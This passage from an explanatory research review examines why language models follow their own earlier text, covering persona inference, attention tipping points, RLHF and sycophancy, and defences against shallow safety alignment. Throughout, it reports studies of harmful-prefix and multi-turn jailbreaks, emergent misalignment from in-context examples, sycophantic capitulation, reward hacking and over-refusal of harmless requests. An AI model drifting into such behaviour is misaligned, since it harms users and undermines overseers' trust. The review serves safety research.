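Here b is the prior log-odds and a is the effect of one unit of steering. Steering adds a fixed amount whatever the context contains, so the researchers interpret it as a change to the prior, while examples supply evidence. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than not:

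N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the discounted version of the invented example, steering that added 2 to the log-odds would move the flip from turn 40 to turn 20. The same steering would have almost no visible effect after two turns, when the persona is still very improbable.

The researchers fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour and then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas, and the correlation for the transition points was 0.97. However, they did not test the equation on a persona it had not been fitted to. The effect of steering followed the curve only at moderate strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The three models in the main tests and their replications had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it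 is unknown whether the constants behave the same way in much larger models.

A good fit also doesn't show that the model is inferring a character. Bigelow and colleagues found similar curves on a task with no persona, in which they gave the model financial news sentences with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around. An ordinary assistant would reject most of what these personas say, so a model that had only learned to reverse its usual answers would match the personas almost as well.

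### Inference or copying

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the estimate inside the model. They first trained small models on sequences of dice rolls. Each sequence came from one of three biased dice, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each die after any number of rolls. The models' internal activity was close to a weighted average of three directions, one per die, and the weights closely followed the exact probabilities. When the researchers changed the weights, the models' predictions moved towards the matching mixture of dice, which means the models were using the weights to make their predictions.

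The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas from the collection Bigelow and colleagues had used. The weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95. This evidence is weaker than the dice results, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for a chat model and the researchers did not alter the weights to see whether behaviour changed. The weights also had to add up to one across the three personas, and none was assigned to the ordinary assistant, so the result shows which of the three the context resembled but not whether the model had left its usual persona.

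Small models trained on many different dice could also predict rolls of a die that was not in their training data, using the statistics of the earlier rolls in the context. This ability depended on a separate part of their activity. Removing that part eliminated 95.8% of the improvement the models gained from context on unfamiliar dice, but only 4.0% on familiar ones. If chat models work similarly, a conversation could change their behaviour either by making a familiar persona more probable or by providing a new pattern that they learn during the conversation.

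The simplest way to follow a pattern is to copy it. Many language models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying is enough to explain how Llama 3.1 8B learns a hidden map. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring, moved at random between neighbouring words, and showed the model the resulting sequence. The model could predict the next word well by either inferring the map or copying transitions it had already seen.

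When half of the context came from each map, both maps were visible at once in separate dimensions of the model's activity. Copying alone should have produced a single blend. The researchers also transplanted activity from the end of a grid sequence into a ring sequence that ended on the same word. The model's predictions then followed the grid, even for connections that had never appeared in the ring sequence. This does not rule out copying, because those connections may have appeared in the grid sequence, and the transplanted activity could have carried a copied prediction with it.

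In a further test, Kowalyshyn and colleagues added the average difference between grid and ring activity to the model's activity on new ring sequences. This moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way to the grid, but had much less effect on the connections that had not appeared. They conclude that inference and copying operate together.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Copying can't easily explain bad behaviour that spreads to subjects the examples don't cover. Afonin and colleagues reported such a case in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). They put examples of bad answers from one narrow field in the context and then asked unrelated questions. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time. With 256 examples, the rate reached 58% in the worst case.

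Persona inference predicts this, because someone who keeps giving reckless advice about money is probably reckless about other things. When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the models justified the harm by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona in 67.5% of the reasoning behind misaligned answers. Liu and colleagues' low rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, after only eight examples and no request to continue, also fits the idea that evidence for a persona accumulates gradually, though the two studies used different models and material.

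The written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it is often inaccurate about what influenced a model's answers. A model could also have learned a general rule, such as giving bad answers to everything, without attributing the answers to any character. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by looking for traits that the character would probably have but that the rule doesn't require. For example, a model that had inferred that its earlier answers came from a reckless adviser might boast or dismiss experts even in factually correct answers.

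### A tipping point in the mathematics of attention

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, explain sudden flips without personas. The first version of their explanation, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), attributed a flip to attention that spreads "so thin it suddenly snaps". Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the two physicists published a study in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026.

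The fuller formula comes from Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They divide output into a desirable type, B, and an undesirable type, D, and represent each type by the average of the model's internal vectors for six sample phrases. The dot product of two vectors, written B·D, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is larger when the vectors point in similar directions and when they are longer. Johnson and Huo then reduce the whole model to one attention step:

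- Attention compares the latest phrase with every phrase so far and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with the dot product. The weights add up to one.
- The weighted average of the phrases is a new vector, which Johnson and Huo call a compass needle.
- The next phrase is of whichever type has the larger dot product with the needle.

If the conversation favours B at first, the model produces a B phrase, which joins the average. This seems as though it should make further B phrases safer. But if D is a longer vector, B·D can be larger than B·B, and then every B phrase pulls the needle towards D. The number of B phrases before the flip is:

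n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)]

The sum runs over the phrases P already in the conversation, and the result is rounded up. The published version also divides the exponents by a scaling constant, set to 1 here. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours desirable output, and the denominator measures how much each desirable phrase reduces that preference. If B·B is larger than B·D, desirable output reinforces itself and a flip need not occur.

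Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral phrase A = (0.4, −0.3). A flip is possible because B·D (0.72) is larger than B·B (0.64). One possible conversation consists of A, then two phrases of another kind, C, then A again. If C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula gives 0.14 and the output flips after one desirable phrase. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3 and the output flips after four.

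They tested the formula on six small models, the largest with 410 million parameters, using three loaded questions such as whether the Earth is flat. It correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or after a delay in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting immediate undesirable output would have been right in 13 cases, three fewer than the formula. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. None of these models had chat training.

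The formula leaves out most of a real model. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), Huo and Johnson acknowledge that this one-step version was massively oversimplified and extend it to many layers. They report that GPT-2 still tipped into repeating itself when they removed everything except attention, which supports their claim that attention alone can cause a flip.

### What would tell the accounts apart

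Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm, apparently the same people whose logs Mehta and colleagues studied. The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the strongest predictor of an undesirable reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length made no significant difference. Johnson and Huo argue that this pattern rules out explanations based on length, recency or a persistent topic. But they did not consider persona inference, which also predicts that earlier undesirable content matters more than length alone.

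The two accounts differ on what happens when a conversation grows while the share of bad content stays the same. In the attention formula, the weights sum to one, so doubling every part of the conversation doesn't change the next output. Under persona inference, evidence accumulates, so a longer conversation should strengthen whichever persona the evidence favours. Johnson and Huo's result for length doesn't show which account is right, because conversations that favoured the assistant could have cancelled out those that favoured a harmful persona. Moore and colleagues did hold the share constant for GPT-5.4, and delusion-related replies still became more common in longer conversations. That favours persona inference, although the users' messages may have contributed to the increase.

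Adding good replies would be another test of the two accounts. If the model infers a persona, a good reply is evidence for the assistant and should delay a flip. In the attention formula, a good reply brings the flip closer whenever B·D is larger than B·B. *State-Dependent Safety Failures* reports that inserting refusals made compliance less likely. Persona inference predicts this result, but the formula is also consistent with it when B·B is larger. An experimenter would therefore need to calculate the dot products first and choose conversations where the accounts make different predictions.

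Denials may be the clearest way to test the formula against the idea that the model infers a character. Johnson and Huo's vectors misclassified a small model's output twice, and both cases involved negation, because "the Earth is not flat" has nearly the same words, and so nearly the same vector, as the claim it denies. A context full of such denials should push a model towards the false claim if the formula is right, but away from it if the model is inferring who would write them.

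Both accounts could also be partly right, since a model may use attention to carry out the inference. Yan and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network used in these models, can compute the Bayesian prediction from the kind of weighted average they found in their dice models. In that case, the formula might describe small models that represent phrases crudely, while persona inference might describe larger models that represent what the phrases imply about their writer.

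## What RLHF contributes

A language model can follow its own earlier text without any RLHF. The small models whose flips Johnson and Huo predicted had no chat training, and the self-delusion theory of Ortega and colleagues applies to any model that has learned to predict what informed people write. RLHF could strengthen this tendency, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and the mathematics of its training objective helps distinguish these possibilities.

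### The penalised objective

The penalty that developers subtract from the reward in RLHF's last stage is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, the version that entered this stage. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the average reward minus this penalty has an exact optimum:

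π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a possible next answer, r(x,y) is its reward, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. The penalty keeps the optimum from putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, so the reference model's tendencies persist, including any tendency to follow earlier text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

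Suppose the next answer is either harmful or safe, β in the formula is 1, and the safe answer's reward is higher by 5. RLHF then multiplies the reference model's odds of a harmful answer, given the conversation so far, by e⁻⁵, or about 1/148.

| Conversation so far | Reference odds of harm | Reward gap | Probability of harm after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant history | 1 to 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
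| Earlier harmful answers | 100 to 1 | 5 | 40% |
| Earlier harmful answers that make the request look benign | 100 to 1 | 3 | 83% |

The reward gap is 5 in both the first and second rows, but in the second the history has raised the initial odds of the harmful answer. To hold harm at 0.7%, the gap would have to grow to 9.6. In the third row, the reward model also penalizes the harmful answer less.

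Taking logarithms separates the two influences:

effect of history on log-odds = change in the reference model's log-odds + (fall in the reward gap)/β

Between the first row and the third, the reference model contributes 4.6 and the reward contributes 2. If the gap between the trained and reference models' log-odds stays the same whatever the history, RLHF neither adds to nor reduces consistency bias, measured in log-odds. This can be hard to see in percentages. The same history moves the reference model from 50% to 99% and the trained model from 0.7% to 40%, but both shifts are about 4.6 in log-odds.

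Real training only approximates this optimum, and a network trained on some conversations has to generalise to others. The penalty may also matter less than the formula implies, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so its log-odds reflect more than web text.

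Four proposals describe how RLHF might add to the bias:

- Raters prefer coherent conversation, so answers that fit the earlier ones earn more reward.
- Reward for agreeing with the user spills over into agreement with the model's own past.
- Safety data consist mostly of short exchanges, so the reward gap is unreliable after a long history.
- Training for one stable assistant character also trains loyalty to what that character has said.

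### A taste for coherent conversation

Direct tests of the first proposal are hard to find, but one study of sycophancy partly tests it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took many factual questions and had a model write, for each one, 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with public reward models. In some conversations, the user was disputing a correct answer the assistant had already given.

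On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that gave in to the user, and the share was slightly higher when the user contested an earlier answer. On most prompts, the scores favoured standing by the earlier answer. But that answer was also correct, so the reward models may have been rewarding accuracy rather than coherence. A test of coherence would start from a wrong answer, follow it with a neutral question, and check whether the reward model scores a reply that builds on the mistake higher than one that doesn't.

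### Sycophancy before and after preference training

The spillover proposal is correct only if RLHF makes models agree more with users and this tendency extends to the models' own earlier answers. Researchers have studied only the first condition in any depth.

Two early papers shaped the view that RLHF increases sycophancy, and other researchers often cite them as evidence for it. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023) found that large models tend to agree with opinions the user has stated. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's team found this agreement in pretrained models too, and that RLHF neither added to it nor removed it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

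Shapira and colleagues used the formula to work out when RLHF should increase sycophancy. Under light training, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a false belief receive a higher average reward than answers that correct it. The increase is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, so a model that almost never agrees barely changes. They tested the reward condition by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement was rewarded more than correction, and rarer on the other prompts.

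*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families whose developers had released a version after each training stage. The table shows the scores in per cent. The first test measures how often the model abandoned correct maths and medical answers when challenged. The second measures agreement with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third covers habits such as validating the user and accepting a doubtful premise when responding to requests for personal advice.

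| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
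| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase on opinions and advice came before preference training. OLMo 3's largest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came afterward, during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check.

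These results don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so raters' preferences may have influenced it indirectly. Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's activity that corresponded to sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the training pairs scored higher along it than the rejected ones.

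In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged the answer in one of eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The rate fell slightly in Tülu 3, as it did in Yang and colleagues' test.

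Both families used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward, which is the formula above solved for r, apart from a constant. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

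The preference pairs contained no clear examples of a model giving in to the user. The preferred answers endorsed the user's stance 5.93% of the time and the rejected ones 6.41%. The student had learned a difference between its two teachers that was slight in any one pair but present across the whole dataset. Preference training can therefore greatly increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers. A teacher's consistency bias might pass to a student in the same way, though Blank and colleagues did not test that.

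Even when preference training makes a model more agreeable, it may not make the model more likely to stick to its earlier answers, because sycophancy can also counteract consistency bias.

### Base and post-trained models with the same history

A direct test would give a base model and its RLHF-trained version the same conversation, with and without the earlier answers. Such comparisons are very hard to find. *Written Once, Read Differently* came close to this test. It found that amplifying a planted answer inside the model had the opposite of the intended effect more often after instruction tuning.

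Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five families. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then objected without giving a reason or another answer. The researchers counted only questions the model had answered correctly, and grouped them by how strongly it had favoured the right option before the objection.

The base models abandoned 20% or fewer of their answers in nearly every group. Every post-trained version abandoned more than its base model at every level of certainty. The released versions generally abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Yet post-training had also made the models more certain before any objection, when the favoured option's lead in log-odds was about two to twenty times as large as in the base model.

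Yao and colleagues also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The post-trained models followed the suggestion 12–52% of the time when it came with the original question, and 61–100% of the time when it came after the model had answered. Having their own answer in the context did not keep the models from abandoning it, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible answer made models less likely to change it. However, a suggestion made after the model has answered also expresses disagreement and comes last in the context, so the presence of the answer is not the only difference between the two versions.

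Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from which Tülu 3 was built, abandoned 59.0% of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test, but at most 20% in any group after the bare objection in Yao and colleagues' test. The form of the challenge probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used four escalating rebuttals, the last of which cited a source. When the user in Yao and colleagues' test named a wrong answer, the model adopted it about half the time. The scoring also differed, since Yang and colleagues had a language model grade free-form answers, while Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters.

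These comparisons also don't isolate RLHF from the rest of chat training. They can't for Meta's own models, because Meta releases no versions between base and instruct, as *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out. Where Yao and colleagues could separate the stages, the pattern varied by model. Tülu 3's rate of giving in was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. OLMo 2's rate rose at every stage.

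The most useful missing experiment on consistency bias would be to plant a wrong or harmful answer, follow it with a neutral request, and repeat the test after each stage of training. The persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues can't separate the effects of these stages because it used only finished chat models.

### Short exchanges

If training includes few long conversations, nothing ensures that the reward gap after a long history matches the gap after a single request. The third row of the worked example shows a possible result. A similar weakness can arise within one answer if refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens.

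The available evidence concerns preference data in general, not safety data specifically. Blank and colleagues report that only 4% of OLMo 3's preference data had more than one turn, yet the rate of giving in on the second turn more than doubled. Training on mostly single-turn data can therefore change behaviour in the second turn, and refusals learned from single requests may carry over too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that refusals even became more common in long harmless dialogues, so the problem would have to come from the content of long conversations rather than their length.

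Researchers could easily test this proposal by using a reward model to score the same two answers, one harmful and one safe, after conversation histories of different lengths and kinds. If the gap between the scores shrank after a history of small concessions, the reward model would be adding to the bias. If the gap stayed the same, the reference model would be the more likely source.

### One stable character

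Reinforcement learning can train a model to stay in character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that were rewarded for consistency while playing human characters. In an education task, the trained models kept almost perfectly to their assigned characters.

The same study suggests that staying in character may be different from staying consistent with past statements. It tested ordinary chat models in dialogues of up to 300 lines. As the dialogues grew longer, Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model drifted further from their assigned characters, but their lines became more consistent with their own earlier ones.

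If the persona-inference account is right, character training would raise the model's prior probability that it is the ordinary assistant. An uncharacteristic answer, such as a harmful one planted in the context, would then have less influence on the next answer. But this prior gives the model no reason to disown an honest mistake, since a helpful assistant might well make one. How often the model corrects such mistakes would depend largely on whether developers also train the character to admit errors.

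### Consistency training

Some developers use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related versions of the same input, such as different wordings or formats, or across repeated samples. The reward does not depend on whether the model agrees with its earlier turns. The method is appealing because the training signal comes from the model's own output, so people don't have to write correct answers.

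In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven consistency training methods on models they had first fine-tuned to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on about 20 examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. They tested whether the models also confirmed wrong answers, and then applied consistency training. In one method, the model writes three answers to each question, and the researchers train it on the one it gave the highest average probability per token.

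Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 43 of the 174 runs with sycophantic models, but it usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable pattern that survives rewording, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt.

Africa and Mani compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using five methods with five runs each. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base model and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. They conclude that RLHF strongly protects against this increase in sycophancy.

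The result is indirect evidence that post-training can protect a model as well as harm it, but a ceiling effect could also explain it. Sycophancy averaged 77.6% across the study's models before consistency training, so if the instruction-tuned version already agreed nearly every time, its sycophancy had little room to increase.

In another test, Africa and Mani had a separate reward model choose the best of several answers, then trained the sycophantic models on its choices. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. When they trained models on a single most-probable answer, with no selection, average sycophancy hardly changed. Selection by a reward model, which is close to what RLHF does, can therefore slightly increase sycophancy, even though a finished round of post-training seems to limit it.

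## Training models to turn back from their own earlier answers

Consistency bias may persist because models rarely practise abandoning a bad answer. If so, giving them that practice should reduce the bias, and trying it would also test this explanation. Activation capping, deleting earlier replies and consistency training don't teach a model to abandon a bad answer.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

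Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far safety training had changed two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, at each position in an answer. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position k, they compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model:

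D(k) = KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the request and y is the harmful answer. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had made the model unlikely to start a harmful answer but had barely changed how likely it was to continue one. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first factor to 0.1% but leaves the second at 90%, the model will almost never give the answer when asked, but it will complete it 90% of the time once the first token is in place. Llama 2's chat model came fairly close to this pattern. It rarely answered harmful requests directly, but it produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when its answer already began with five tokens of a harmful answer,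 and 57.0% of the time when it began with forty.

Whether a model refused also depended on how its answer began. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a standard refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The same tendency that makes a model continue a harmful answer therefore also led the base model to complete a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

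Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training doesn't teach a model to turn back once it has started a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. RLHF trains a model on its own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why a refusal's later tokens contribute little to training. Supervised training raises the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, and a refusal's later tokens are easy to predict from its opening. The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In tests on two Llama base models, the probabilities did rise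 sharply after the opening, but the researchers count values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the increase is still half its maximum, so predictability probably explains only part of the pattern.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the pattern to token position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive a training signal from many parts of the answer, while late tokens receive one only from their own part.

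### Practice at recovering

Qi and colleagues tested the missing-practice explanation by training a model on 256 examples they wrote, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the draws during training, the refusal came at the start, and in the rest it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary requests, with its original answers as targets.

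After this training, Llama 2 continued a harmful opening only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. Its win rate against an older model on general instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The bias seems to come largely from a lack of practice at refusing late in an answer, since such a small set of late refusals should have had less effect if the late position itself were the main obstacle. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't make the bias unavoidable.

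The model may still have learned to recover only at the depths covered in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with this kind of training on much longer harmful openings, and after 500 tokens the models refused only about 40% of the time. The effect was also fragile, as fifty steps of ordinary instruction tuning cut one model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

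Training can affect later tokens without any examples of recovery. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters that had no safety training and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. A pair was easy if the model's answer was already closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training had three stages. The pool of pairs gradually widened during each stage, and the model from one stage became the reference for the next.

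To measure depth, they calculated how much training had suppressed each token of an unsafe answer:

suppression(t) = log π_before(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_after(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary direct preference optimisation made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less probable (an average suppression of 3.3), while the curriculum made it about 8,000 times less probable (an average of 9.0). On three benchmarks unlike the training data, harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. When Qwen3-8B's answer started with harmful text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. The models still refused almost none of the harmless requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones.

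Suppression roughly tripled over the whole answer, slightly more than the 2.7-fold increase between positions 20 and 100. The curriculum therefore strengthened suppression throughout the answer rather than shifting it from the opening to later tokens.

### Re-inserting the assistant marker

A model may continue a harmful answer because it no longer represents the text as harmful, or because it still does but nothing prompts it to act on that information. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant turn partway through a harmful answer, so the model began a new answer. Models that had been continuing the harmful text then often refused.

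They turned this into two defences that need no change to the model's weights. In the first, the system copies the conversation at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the answer continue. In the second, a simple classifier uses the model's internal activity at the inserted marker to decide whether to stop the answer.

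The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data across several model families. Classifiers trained on activity at the last word of the answer did worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, as answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate at the marker but harder at the last word.

The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The refusal rates are ranges over four sets of harmful requests.

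| Defence | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest requests refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Marker, then the model's own continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker, then the classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last two figures for harmless requests count only the cases where the added check intervened and exclude the model's own refusals. The classifier takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the answer is, whereas a separate safety model takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. Some harmful text can still appear before a check stops it. The classifier requires access to the model's internal activity. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn either defence off.

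The classifier's accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the model detects the problem while it continues, because a trained classifier can find information that the model never uses. The refusals are stronger evidence because the model produced them without further training. However, in a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, the marker often failed to produce a refusal even though the classifier still detected nearly all the harm. That model contained information about the harm but had not learned to act on it.

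In this experiment, the harmful text was still in an assistant turn after the marker was added, and the models refused anyway, so appearing to have written it did not prevent them from turning back. The marker put the model at the start of an answer, where it had learned to refuse. Similarly, Tsui had found that Llama sometimes wrote this marker just before correcting itself.

The remedy is limited because every reply in an ordinary conversation already starts with an assistant marker, yet models still drift over many turns. The tests used plainly harmful requests and answers, while a conversation that drifts gradually may contain no single message that would prompt a refusal.

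### Safety over whole conversations

If models drift because their training includes few long conversations, adding long ones should reduce the drift, and training on single exchanges should not. Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used only 400 single requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and tested the resulting models on seven kinds of multi-turn attack. Their method concentrates training on selected tokens. For each token j of the safe answer, the researchers calculated rⱼ, the difference between the log-probability that the original model gave the token and the log-probability from a copy whose capacity to refuse other researchers had removed. They then gave each token partial credit for what followed:

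Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

When λ is 0.5, a first token with r = 1 followed by a last token with r = 1.5 receives 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the last token's 1.5. A word that leads into a refusal can therefore count for more than the refusal word itself. At up to ten positions in the unsafe answer, the method discourages both the word used and its most likely substitutes.

After training, the attacks succeeded 28.98% of the time on average across five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 51.88% for the best competing method on each model. One kind of attack still succeeded 53.96% of the time. The comparison with the untrained models is less reliable because the published results before training are identical for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 27B on all seven attacks.

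Training also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more harmless XSTest requests, 17.23% compared with 5.48% before. This greater tendency to refuse any request does not fully explain why the model resisted more attacks. With a milder setting, Llama refused 12.15% of the harmless requests and attacks succeeded 31.32% of the time. With a competing method that had nearly the same refusal rate, 11.75%, attacks succeeded 59.28% of the time.

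Li and colleagues also derived a condition under which training on single requests must carry over. Suppose training divides the probability of unsafe words by e^Δ after a single request, and a long conversation can change that probability by a factor of up to e^ε. The share of the original probability that remains in the long conversation is then at most:

e^(2ε − Δ)

If training makes unsafe words 20 times less probable (Δ ≈ 3) and ε is 1, at most 37% of their original probability remains. If ε is 1.5, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any reduction. Consistency bias would increase ε, because it makes unsafe words more probable after earlier unsafe answers than after a single request. The bound also applies only to conversations whose purpose matches a request in the training data.

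Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, trained on whole conversations instead. They used two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text. The models first learned from safe example conversations of up to ten turns. In the reinforcement learning that followed, another model wrote each new user message in response to the last answer, aiming at its weaknesses. The reward combined the worst turn with the average:

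R = λ × (lowest turn reward) + (1 − λ) × (average turn reward)

If nine turns earn 0.9 and one earns 0.1, the average is 0.82, but the reward with λ at 0.5 is 0.46. One bad turn therefore lowers the reward much more than it lowers the average.

On five sets of multi-turn conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 24.66 to 64.89 out of 100, and its helpfulness score rose from 46.48 to 72.35. Safety on single requests also improved, from 56.21 to 87.89. The helpfulness scores come from safety benchmarks, so they do not directly measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

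Hu and colleagues also measured when safety first failed, using a method from medical statistics. At each turn, they divided the number of conversations that failed for the first time, dᵢ, by the number still safe until then, nᵢ. The estimated probability of remaining safe through turn t is:

S(t) = product over turns i ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

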